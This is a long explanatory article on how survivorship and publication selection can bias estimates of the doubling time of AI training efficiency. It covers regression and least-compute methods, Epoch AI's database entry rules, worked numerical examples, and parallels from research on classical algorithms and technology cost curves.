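# Survivorship and publication selection in samples of historical AI models

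## How doubling times are estimated from past AI models

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Better model designs, training procedures and data all contribute to it. Researchers usually express its speed as a doubling time, which is how long it takes for training efficiency to double, so that the same ability requires half as much computing.

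Nobody can observe doubling times directly, so most estimates come from collections of past models that list each model's release date, test score and training computation. These collections are not random samples, because failed training runs rarely leave a public trace, journals and leaderboards favour good results, and researchers tend to report their best run. Statisticians call the absence of failures survivorship and the preference for favourable results publication selection. Whether either one distorts an estimated doubling time, and in which direction, depends on the estimation method.

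The rate of efficiency progress matters for both forecasting and regulation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed hardware and staff. This happened in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Some proposals for governing AI apply only to models above a threshold of training compute, and *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a threshold has to come down as dangerous models take less compute to train.

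### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a good approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

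Loss is a model's average prediction error on test text, and lower is better. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a loss of about 3.0 and means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula for that regularity. The version behind much of this literature comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on the Chinchilla model:

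L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as parameters and data increase, at rates set by the scaling exponents α and β.

A scaling law lets researchers measure the gains from better methods and from more compute on the same scale. Using a method that needs half the compute to reach a given loss is equivalent to doubling the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by how many times more efficient methods have become since a reference year. For example, a training run that uses 10²² FLOP and methods four times as efficient as the reference year's has 4 × 10²² FLOP of effective compute.

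Some authors report efficiency growth as an annual factor and others as a doubling time. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln r. Threefold annual growth gives a doubling time of about 7.6 months, and tenfold growth gives about 3.6 months.

### Fitting all the models at once

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, with perplexity scores on three standard text datasets: two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. About 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training data size that the analysis required. For the main fit, they used at most three models per paper, which removed roughly 50 more.

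They then put time into the scaling law. A model published t years after the reference year counts as if it had N·e^(gt) parameters and D·e^(ht) tokens, where g and h are the yearly rates at which methods make better use of each:

L = A/(N·e^(gt))ᵅ + B/(D·e^(ht))ᵝ

The constant E is dropped because its value could not be estimated precisely from the data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

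The regression yields g and h only as ratios. The data term falls by about 3.6% for each later year of publication among models with equal data, and by about 0.04% for each 1% of extra data among models of the same date. Dividing 0.036 by 0.040 gives h = 0.90. The same calculation for parameters divides 0.004 by 0.068, giving g ≈ 0.06. Their sum is 0.96, which implies a doubling time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published median is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to an annual factor of about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

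Neither yearly effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Their errors offset each other, so their sum is much more stable than either estimate, but the fit is not a reliable guide to how much of the gain came from data and how much from parameters. Dividing by a scaling exponent that is estimated too low also makes progress look too fast, which Whitfill (2025) criticizes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

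The choice of formula also adds uncertainty. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it from the others. Pooling the ten best gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months, close to the headline estimate, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extended over 2014 to 2023, the paper's trend implies that better methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This figure is an extrapolation. The authors caution that nothing in the dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, though they would hardly expect to find one, because early researchers were unlikely to have trained models on very large amounts of compute. The figure is also sensitive to the length of the period and the doubling time. A factor of 22,000 is about 14.4 doublings, which take ten years at 8.4 months each; nine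 years would give only about 7,400. Over ten years, the two ends of the published interval for the doubling time give roughly 340-fold and 100 million-fold.

The 8.4-month doubling time is now out of date. Its data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. The estimate excludes improvements in post-training, the later phase that produced today's reasoning models.

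### Following the least compute

In the other main method, which does not use a scaling law, the analyst picks a level of performance, goes in order of release through the models that reached it, and keeps each one that needed less training compute than any before it. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against time. The slope gives the time it takes for the required compute to halve, which is the doubling time of efficiency.

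Ho and colleagues tried a simpler, related method on their own data, fitting lines through all the models whose loss was close to that of a well-known model. The estimated doubling time was 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 and 6.9 months at the level of Gopher. They set the method aside because changing the reference level alone changed the estimate by a factor of 2.5, and because few later models had both a matching loss and a known amount of compute.

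Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, found this approach more intuitive and applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, scored on an average of ten benchmarks. The compute required to reach a given performance level fell 16-fold per year by the median across levels and nearly 60-fold by a weighted mean. The method makes fewer assumptions than the regression, but each line is based on only a few models, at most eight in Scher's main results.

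### How far the estimates disagree

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a co-lead author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Including their error ranges, the estimates for pre-training ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own guess, which also counted post-training, was 10-fold a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though Ho warned that this might shift from day to day. Using updated data, Ho also restated the 2024 result as 3-fold a year with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, the upper end of which is ten times the original.

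| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the published range | 1.1× | about 7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, as published in 2024 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) |
| Ho's guess in the Epoch AI review | 10× (2–50×) | 3.6 months (2.1–12) |
| Scher, median | 16× | about 3 months |
| High end of the published range | 300× | about 1.5 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives the older interval, an efficiency improvement by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, which it attributes to a 2024 study. Training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of about 5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. If efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, larger training runs contribute more to effective compute than better methods do, but if it grows by a factor of 10, better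 methods contribute more.

Some of the spread may arise because there is no single rate to estimate. A single doubling time assumes that a new method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this assumption is wrong. They extrapolated that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose advantage grows with scale: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. A later post by the same group, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, estimated a gain of only about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. If they are right, much of a measured trend reflects growing training budgets, and it would slow if budgets stopped growing.

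### Typical models, best practice and followers

The estimates also measure different things. A question about how fast AI is becoming more efficient may refer to any of three quantities.

- **The typical model.** How much more efficient is the average model released this year than the average model of an earlier year? This describes the field as a whole.
- **Best practice.** How fast do the most efficient methods in anyone's hands improve? A forecast of what a leading developer could do with a fixed stock of chips needs this.
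- **Followers.** Once somebody has reached a capability, how fast does the compute needed to match it fall? This is the number for a regulator worried about dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters.

The speeds need not agree, because followers have advantages that pioneers lack. Scher explains that followers can train on the outputs of the model they are chasing, and that they know the goal is reachable. Even within one dataset, the rate depends on which models are tracked. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a rate of about 6-fold a year from the most capable models at each date and about 9-fold from those with the best methods for their compute, though both estimates have wide intervals.

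In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) regressed scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, on training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with separate adjustments for release period and developer. The progress shared by all developers came to a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The regression coefficients put the factor at about 7.8 already in the middle period, which looks more like a single step than steady growth, so it would be rash to calculate a doubling time from these results.

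Differences in efficiency between models of the same period were larger than the shared gain. The most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did on average. Among the main developers' models, after adjusting for developer and period, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score. It fell 50-fold among major developers alone and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included, so the choice of models changed the estimated decline by a factor of about 160.

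A sample can serve one purpose well and mislead about another. A leaderboard full of small open models is reasonable for measuring followers, but it reveals little about best practice inside the largest companies, which seldom publish their training compute. A list of famous models leaves out ordinary ones, so it cannot describe the typical model. Quoting the resulting numbers side by side hides these differences. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, which runs from a regression on pre-training to Scher's line for followers. A reader could easily mistake this range for the uncertainty around one quantity.

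### Constant and changing selection

Models of similar date show a 41-fold spread, so which ones enter the data matters a great deal. But a dataset made up entirely of unusually good models can still give the right doubling time.

Measure each model's efficiency in doublings since the reference year. In year t the average model stands at t/T, where T is the true doubling time in years. Any one model lies above or below that by its latent algorithm quality, meaning how much better or worse its developer's methods are than the average of the year. Over all models this quality averages zero. Over the models that enter the dataset it averages some other number, s(t), which is the strength of the selection. Then

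average recorded efficiency = t/T + s(t), and so fitted rate = 1/T + (yearly change in s).

If selection shifts every point up by the same amount, s, the slope of the fitted trend doesn't change, so the doubling time is still correct. The trend's level is too high, which matters for estimating how much compute an average developer needs today. The fitted doubling time is too short if s grows because the record becomes more selective over time, and too long if s shrinks.

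Suppose efficiency truly doubles every 8 months, or 1.5 times a year. In the first year, the recorded models are on average twice as efficient as the typical model of their time, and ten years later they are eight times as efficient. Selection has then added two doublings over ten years, or 0.2 a year, which makes the fitted doubling time 7.1 months. If the advantage instead shrinks from eightfold to twofold, the fitted doubling time is 9.2 months. Neither error is large compared with the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. But if the same changes happen over two years, the fitted doubling time is 4.8 months in the first case and 24 months in the second. A given change in selection therefore distorts estimates from short recent windows far more than estimates from a decade of data.

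The rule concerns the trend over time and assumes the effect of compute is known. If selection depends on how much compute a model used, it can also distort the scaling exponent in a regression over all models, which makes the rate wrong even if s never changes.

A fixed entry rule does not guarantee constant selection either. For example, a dataset might admit every model with a perplexity below 40. In an early year, only developers with exceptional methods or budgets could meet that threshold, but a decade later almost anyone could. As the threshold becomes easier to meet, s shrinks and the fitted trend understates progress. A rule that admits only record-breaking scores may come closer to constant selection, because the score required changes as the field improves. Selection is constant when the recorded models keep the same advantage over the other models of their year, but those other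 models are missing from the data.

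## Checking which models entered the dataset

An analyst can't tell from the recorded models alone whether selection was constant over the years. They also have to find out how models got into the dataset, which ones were left out, and whether the reasons for including or excluding them changed.

### From training run to data point

A training run can affect an estimate only if it passes through several stages, and some models are lost at each one. The developer must finish the run and then release the model or publish a paper about it. A curator must notice the model, somebody must test it on the chosen benchmark, and the documentation must be good enough to work out its compute, parameters and training data.

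Training runs fail because training becomes unstable, money runs out or early results disappoint. Failed runs use compute but produce no finished model to evaluate, so a dataset of finished models makes each year's methods look better than they were. If a third of runs fail every year, this bias is constant and the estimated doubling time is still right. If developers learn to avoid failures, the average run becomes more efficient, but the dataset doesn't capture that gain and the fitted trend understates progress.

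Many finished models never appear in public. A research group may shelve a model that does not beat published scores, while a company may keep its best model to itself. The shelved models are probably worse than average and the secret ones better, so their absence can raise or lower the average performance recorded in the dataset.

Curators find models through news, citations, leaderboards and literature reviews, all of which favour large companies and popular subjects. An unremarkable model from a small university group is easy to miss, and it gets harder to find as it ages.

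Benchmarks narrow the sample again, because Ho and colleagues relied on perplexity scores, which the developers of a translation system have little reason to publish. They tested 25 models themselves to add to the published scores. Training data also changed over time. Many early models learned only from the benchmark's own training text, while later ones learned from large text collections that did not always include Wikipedia. In one result the paper cites, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change in data lowered it as much as almost four years of progress would. They expect the problem to affect only a few models, from around the time of GPT-2.

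Poor documentation causes the largest measurable loss of models. According to its *Records* page, Epoch AI's database has training compute figures for 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%) and parameter counts for 2,377 (64%). At least 948 models therefore have a parameter count but no compute figure.

Analysts can sometimes estimate training compute that a paper does not report. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that most papers on image classifiers do not report total compute. They estimated it from the model's architecture, the number of training images and the number of passes through them. Where they used training time and hardware instead, they often had to assume that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. Such estimates allow analysts to include many more models, but only those whose papers give the training details. Epoch AI has the number of passes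 for 22% of the models in its dataset and the training time for 15%.

Models that drop out at this late stage leave a partial record. If a dataset contains perplexities and dates for models whose parameter counts are missing, an analyst can compare their perplexities with those of fully documented models from the same year. A gap that stays the same from year to year is fairly harmless. If the gap widens or narrows, the documentation requirement may be distorting the trend, although a change in the undocumented models' budgets could produce the same pattern.

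### How changing coverage bends a trend

An invented example shows the size and direction of the error. Five models appear every year, all trained with the same compute. Their efficiencies are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 doublings relative to that year's average. The average rises by one doubling a year, so the true doubling time is 12 months.

Suppose that only the best model survives from year 0, the best three from year 4, and all five from year 8. This happens when people remember only the landmarks of an early period and later start to keep full records. If entry criteria instead become stricter over time, the sample contains all five models from year 0, the best three from year 4, and only the best from year 8.

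| Models in the record | Average efficiency in year 0 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five every year | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 months |
| One, then three, then five | 2 | 5 | 8 | 16 months |
| Five, then three, then one | 0 | 5 | 10 | 9.6 months |

When coverage broadens, the record gains six doublings over eight years instead of eight doublings, so a fit to all models underestimates the rate of progress. When entry criteria tighten, the record gains ten doublings over the same period, and the fit overestimates the rate.

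When a dataset has few models from its early years, each of them also has a lot of influence on the fitted trend. With broadening coverage, the only model from year 0 is one of nine data points, but it accounts for about half of the variation in dates that determines the slope. If it had been one doubling better, the fitted doubling time would have been 18 months instead of 16. Refitting without the earliest few models is an easy way to check whether an estimate depends on them.

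The example assumes that landmark models were efficient for their time, but some models become famous for their size, or for an idea that proved useful years later. If coverage broadens in the same way but the early survivors are the least efficient models of their year, the fitted doubling time is 9.6 months, so the error has the opposite sign. An analyst therefore needs to know both how many old models people remembered and why.

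### Epoch AI's entry rules

Epoch AI's database supplies data for much of the research on AI trends, including the organisation's own work on algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page sets three conditions for entry: reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, a component that learns, and actual training, which rules out purely theoretical designs. Epoch AI then labels a model notable if it meets any of these criteria:

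- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance at a similar level;
- equal notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

About 30% of the models in the database have this label. They qualified for different reasons, which matters for estimates of efficiency. Any sufficiently expensive model meets the cost criterion, however wasteful its methods. A cheap model with few users usually has to qualify through performance or influence, so selection depends partly on compute. Staff can also use their discretion to include a model because it is efficient. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that has the best cost-efficiency on an important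 task but not the top score.

Epoch AI's published criteria are inconsistent. It gives the citation threshold as 1,000 on the main page of its database and in the *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual whose last listed edit was in February 2024, but as 5,000 on the inclusion page. Most likely, Epoch AI raised the threshold and left the old number on the main page. The definition of a frontier model also varies. The main page counts the top ten models by training compute at the time of release, while the records page counts only the top five. Anyone who uses these labels should save the data and note the date, because the wording on the website may not match the rule used to assign the labels.

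A threshold for total citations is also harder for recent models to meet. A paper from 2016 has had ten years to collect 5,000 citations, while one from 2025 has had little more than a year. If highly cited models are more efficient than others of their time, this stricter selection of recent models makes the fitted doubling time too short. Growth of the field has the opposite effect, because there are more new papers to cite recent models. Citation counts also keep rising, so a model from 2021 may first qualify as notable in 2026, and the same query run in two different years can return different models for the same period.

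The cost criterion partly adjusts itself. The threshold stays at $1 million until a model costs more than $100 million to train, then rises with the record cost. This keeps many ordinary models from qualifying merely because budgets have grown, so selection by budget is steadier than it would be under a fixed threshold, though the rule doesn't hold the efficiency of the admitted models constant.

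### Model families, time lags and coverage

When a developer releases several sizes of the same model, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. The older guide had a flag for leaving out smaller family members, so that one architecture would not be counted many times. This is reasonable for tracking the largest training runs, but it removes comparisons that are useful for measuring efficiency. Models of different sizes from one family share a developer, a date and mostly the same methods, so comparing them is one of the cleanest ways to isolate the effect of extra compute. Ho and colleagues instead kept models from the same paper when their parameter counts differed drastically.

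Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases to its database within days, but lesser-known ones may take months. The latest months of any download therefore overrepresent famous models. If famous models are more efficient than average, they make the end of the trend too steep. An analyst can drop the last six to twelve months of data, or refit the same window a year later to see whether late additions change the trend.

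Coverage of the past is much more uneven. On June 13, 2026, the database held 3,545 models. Of these, 215 dated from before 2010, a period for which Epoch AI calls its coverage "quite sparse", with entries mainly from textbooks and reviews. The database held 131 language models from 2010 to 2018, about 16 a year, and 1,801 since 2018, more than 200 a year. Vision models rose from 152 to 536 between the same periods, or from 19 to about 63 a year.

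Epoch AI describes its coverage of language and vision models as most thorough since 2018 and less thorough before then. This is better evidence that coverage broadened than these counts, which do not prove it because developers also trained many more models. If the number of language models in the world had grown 13-fold, the counts would have risen 13-fold even if the dataset had always included the same share. If the early models in the dataset were efficient for their time, a fit to all models from before and after 2018 will underestimate the rate of progress.

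For models from before 2010, even the direction of the selection bias is uncertain. Epoch AI includes models for their historical importance, and it notes that many neural network breakthroughs performed worse than other techniques of their day. One entry is the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine that has no paper of its own. Such models are useful for a history of the field, but there is little reason to use them to estimate the slope of a modern efficiency trend.

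The project's scope has also changed. The older guide recommended downloading only the notable models and mentioned a plan, as of autumn 2023, to add 1,000 more systems. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the documentation covered only notable models until July 2025, when it expanded to every model on record. Two studies that cite the Epoch database may therefore have used very different samples. The full set probably broadens more over time, so fitting it and the notable models separately shows how much the choice of sample affects the results.

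Epoch AI also grades the reliability of its figures. "Confident" values should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a 30-fold error equals about three years of progress. A worse problem is that Epoch AI bases some speculative figures partly on benchmark scores. Inferring a model's compute from its score requires an assumption about its efficiency, so the model can't serve as evidence of efficiency. An analyst should remove these entries, but many of them may belong to secretive companies, and removing them changes the sample. The estimate is therefore worth reporting both with and without them.

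### The language-model sample

Ho and colleagues describe their dataset as models that were historically close to the state of the art, so it is not a sample of typical models. The main text reports about 231 models with enough information to use, but an appendix reports 370, out of about 410 models from 226 papers. The stated requirements are the same in both places, so exclusions for other reasons may explain some of the difference of roughly 140 models. Anyone repeating the work should count the models year by year at each step, because a loss of 140 models matters much more if most come from one period.

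The dataset excludes models that retrieve text from an external store, pruned or compressed models, distilled models (which learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher"), designs found by automated architecture search, and cache models, which use the recent text as a memory when predicting the next word. The stated reason is that these models probably follow different scaling laws. Excluding them is a sensible way to protect the regression, but it narrows the meaning of the result. Distillation and pruning get more performance from a small model, so a regulator who wants to know how little compute followers need to match a capability would want to include them, with the teacher's compute counted separately. How the exclusions affect the doubling time depends on when the excluded models appeared. If efficient distilled models are mostly recent, leaving them out makes the measured trend slower.

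Data are sparse before 2017, and many papers do not report parameter counts. When a paper followed a well-known model without giving a size, the dataset uses the earlier model's parameter count. For some older recurrent networks, it uses a count calculated from the description of the layers. These estimates keep more early models in the sample but add some error to their sizes.

One of the paper's tests shows how hard it is to separate a change in progress from a change in coverage. Ho and colleagues let the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the break in every case, usually slightly but by a very large margin for the 2017 break. They do not regard this as strong evidence of acceleration and note that the test has little statistical power. Broadening coverage in the early years could produce the same pattern,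 because it would slow the fitted trend before the break without changing the later trend.

Splitting the sample by type of model is even less informative. The non-transformer models, about half the data, give a central doubling time of 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that models became less efficient. The central value is close to the main estimate of 8.4 months, but the interval is too wide for this agreement to offer much reassurance.

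A rough calculation can still indicate how large an error changing selection could cause here. If the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a model at the 90th percentile is about 6.4 times as efficient as the median, or 2.7 doublings ahead. If the earliest models in the data were all at the 90th percentile and the latest were at the median, selection would have hidden 0.27 doublings a year over ten years, and the true doubling time would be 7.1 months instead of 8.4. If the earliest were at the median and the latest at the 90th percentile, it would be 10.3 months. Both values are well inside the published interval. The calculation uses a spread measured on newer and much larger models and assumes the effect of compute is known, so it is only a guide to the likely size of the error.

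### The image-classifier sample

Before the work on language models, Erdil and Besiroglu applied a similar regression to 124 image classifiers with scores on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into categories. They estimated that efficiency doubled every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

They excluded re-implementations, meaning older models that someone else had rebuilt and retrained, because they found the reported scores unreliable and were concerned that rebuilt models benefit from newer software. The concern about software applies mainly when an analyst infers compute from training time, since faster software shortens a run without reducing the number of operations. If rebuilt models do look more efficient than the originals, entering them under the original dates makes the early models look too efficient and progress look too slow.

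The exclusion has a drawback, because retraining is one of the few ways to recover a model that nobody scored or documented properly at the time. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained 15 popular open-source image models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the slower rate partly to software and partly to AlexNet's performance being easy to match. Because all 15 models were popular, retraining them did not recover any forgotten ones.

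Like Ho and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu left out models from automated architecture search and took no more than three models from any paper. Most of their data come from later years. They wanted to estimate efficiency separately for each year but had too few models, so they assumed a constant rate of change. Separate yearly estimates could have revealed a jump when coverage changed, whereas a single straight trend includes such a jump in its slope.

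### Choosing problems before looking at progress

Research on conventional algorithms offers a different way to draw a sample. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) selected problems from textbooks and then traced progress on each one. They used the syllabuses of 20 leading computer science programmes to identify 11 subfields, and took one textbook from each subfield for every decade since the 1960s where one existed, for a total of 57. Each problem that the textbook authors considered important defined an "algorithm family", such as the methods for sorting a list by comparing its items. Sherry and Thompson then searched for improvements to each family, drawing on more than 1,137 research papers.

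About half of the 113 families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, doubling in less than three and a half months. For problems with a million data items, the median family improved by 15% a year, doubling in about five years. A researcher who chose a few families by reputation could have found almost any rate of improvement. Sherry and Thompson make this criticism of a 2010 report by US presidential advisers, which claimed that better algorithms had outpaced faster processors in many areas but took its evidence from one type of problem, linear solvers.

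The stagnant families are visible because they were included in the sample whether or not anyone improved them. In datasets of AI models, by contrast, a line of research stops adding entries when it stops producing better models. Old textbooks help here too, because they list problems chosen before anyone knew how much progress would follow.

The method has its own selection effects. Sherry and Thompson preferred frequently cited textbooks and required at least one research paper on each problem. They counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem. A new algorithm that always took half as many steps would not count, so some of the apparently stagnant families may have improved in practice. Others had already reached the mathematical optimum.

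For these reasons, and because the study covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, it does not imply that half of all AI methods stagnate, but it is a reason not to treat the doubling time for language models as the rate for AI in general. Ho and colleagues themselves place language modelling among the fastest-moving fields they compared. A closer equivalent study of AI would start with a list that does not depend on later success, such as every model submitted to a benchmark in a given year, and follow up all the research groups behind those models.

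### Missing technologies in cost curves

Economists who study how technologies become cheaper also depend on surviving records. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used data on 62 technologies to compare formulas for predicting costs. They included any technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures, so a product that failed after six years could not qualify.

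They hoped that including many independent datasets would make any biases random rather than systematic. This works for measurement errors that differ from one technology to the next, but not for a ten-year rule that applies to all 62 technologies, because adding more technologies under the same rule still excludes the same kinds of failure.

The gap limited how well Nagy and colleagues could compare Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which costs fall as total production accumulates. The two laws give nearly identical predictions while production grows exponentially. Telling them apart requires data on technologies whose production slowed or shrank, and the researchers report that their database had too few. Failed products would be an obvious place to look for such technologies.

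Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, began with 66 technologies, again chosen mainly because data were available. They then removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They say openly that they were interested in technologies that improve. But for someone betting on a new technology whose prospects are unknown, the average improvement among the remaining 53 would be too optimistic.

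Farmer and Lafond tested their method by forecasting costs from past dates and comparing the forecasts with later costs. Over long horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant for horizons of up to 11 years. Survivorship from the removal of the 13 technologies does not obviously explain this difference. A technology had to improve over its whole record to stay in the sample, which favours the years used to make a forecast and the years used to check it about equally. Farmer and Lafond also found that their main results hardly changed when they left out parts of the data. This is evidence that no small group of technologies drives the results, but it does not show what the missing technologies would have added.

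## Checking which results were taken from each paper

A paper may involve hundreds of training runs, but it usually contributes only one to three points to a dataset. Its authors choose which runs to report, the dataset's builders choose among those results, and both tend to prefer the best ones. As with the choice of papers, this preference distorts the estimated doubling time only if it gets stronger or weaker over time.

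### Two rounds of choice

Before training a model, researchers set hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, and the strength of regularisation, which keeps the model from memorising its training data. They don't know the best values in advance, so they train many versions and publish the best one. For some of its models, *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) used the best of 60 random candidates. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used an automatic search of about 1,500 trials for one model. An analyst who calculates training compute as 6ND counts only the final run, so the dataset doesn't record the search.

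Dataset builders then make their own selection. When a paper described several models, Ho and colleagues included one only if it used a different benchmark, had a drastically different number of parameters, or relied on a significantly different algorithm. When a paper had ten or more models, they prioritized the lowest perplexity in each category, which is often the number printed in bold. They left out minor variants and ablations (versions with one component changed or removed to measure its effect) if the parameter count stayed the same.

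Such rules stop a few papers with long tables from dominating the fit, but they add a second preference for good results. Erdil and Besiroglu allowed three models per paper, and these had to be among the paper's best. If one paper reports three comparable models and another reports twelve, the sample includes all three from the first but only the best three from the second. With normally distributed scores, those three are on average 1.2 standard deviations better than the average of all twelve, even if the two papers' methods are equally good. This makes the estimated trend too steep if papers report more models each year. When the models in a paper differ mainly in size, the top three are usually the largest, so the rule also removes small models that would help show the effect of compute.

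An analyst who keeps the full tables can fit the trend twice, once with each paper's best result and once with its median result. If the two doubling times differ, the choice among reported results affects the estimated trend.

Ho and colleagues tested their limit of three models per paper by refitting the trend with all the models they had collected, including 14 from the paper on the OPT language models. Models from the same paper tend to miss the trend line in the same direction, so the researchers assumed that errors were equally correlated for any two models from the same paper and uncorrelated for models from different papers. The correlation, which they estimated along with the scaling law, was about 0.45. The doubling time barely changed, at 8.1 months, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months.

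At that correlation, k models from one paper give as much information about the quality of its methods as k / (1 + 0.45(k − 1)) independent models. Fourteen models count as about 2.0 independent models and three as about 1.6, so it is not surprising that the limit made little difference. According to the paper's appendix, the limit removed about 35 models rather than 50.

This check cannot restore unpublished runs, and ablations and minor variants are still missing too, because it reuses models that authors chose to report and that Ho and colleagues chose to collect. It also assumes that each paper's deviation from the trend is random and averages zero. If every paper reports its best run, the deviations all favour the paper's own model. The regression then includes the average advantage in its constants, and any growth in that advantage in its estimated rate of progress.

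### Which figures to copy

Authors also choose how to test a model, and some choices give better scores. Ho and colleagues cite a result in which reversing some of the preprocessing of the WikiText-103 benchmark improved perplexity by about 10%, as much as a year of algorithmic progress. In another result they cite, splitting words into fragments lowered an older network's perplexity by about 30%, equivalent to more than three years of progress. They expect most such differences to be noise, but warn that their estimate of progress would be too fast if test procedures became more favourable over time. When they added vocabulary size to the regression, the doubling time was 8.0 months, with an interval of 4.0 to 17.1, so the way models split up words does not seem to explain the result.

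Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, may matter more. By their rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether this is a distortion depends on the question being studied, because handling long contexts efficiently is itself an algorithmic improvement.

How a curator counts training data affects the central estimate more. Ho and colleagues used the number of tokens in the dataset, regardless of how many times the model read them. When they counted repeated passes and dropped about 90 models whose number of passes was unknown, the doubling time fell to 3.5 months (interval 1.4 to 20.9). When they kept those models and assumed a single pass for each, it was 9.1 months (interval 4.8 to 16.9).

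They describe the results as broadly consistent, and the intervals overlap. But a single pass is a doubtful assumption for models trained on small benchmarks. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language*, for example, used about 400 passes through the Penn Treebank for its word-level models. Anyone reusing this dataset should try to fill in the missing pass counts before worrying about smaller biases.

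### How much the best of many tries improves a score

The effect of reporting the best run depends on the number of tries and how much their results vary. If losses are normally distributed, the best of two tries is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than the mean. This rises to 1.54 for the best of 10, 2.51 for the best of 100 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000, with each tenfold increase in tries adding less than the one before.

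Suppose authors tried 10 settings per paper at the start of a decade and 100 at the end, and that the standard deviation between settings was 5% of the loss. The average reported loss would then improve by 0.97 × 5%, or about 4.8%, with no improvement in methods. The estimates of Ho and colleagues imply that loss falls roughly as training compute to the power 1/20, so a small reduction in loss looks like a large saving in compute:

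false gain = e^(20 × 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 2.6

At 8.4 months per doubling, efficiency doubles 14.3 times in ten years. A 2.6-fold false gain accounts for 1.4 of those doublings. Without them, efficiency doubles 12.9 times, or once every 9.3 months.

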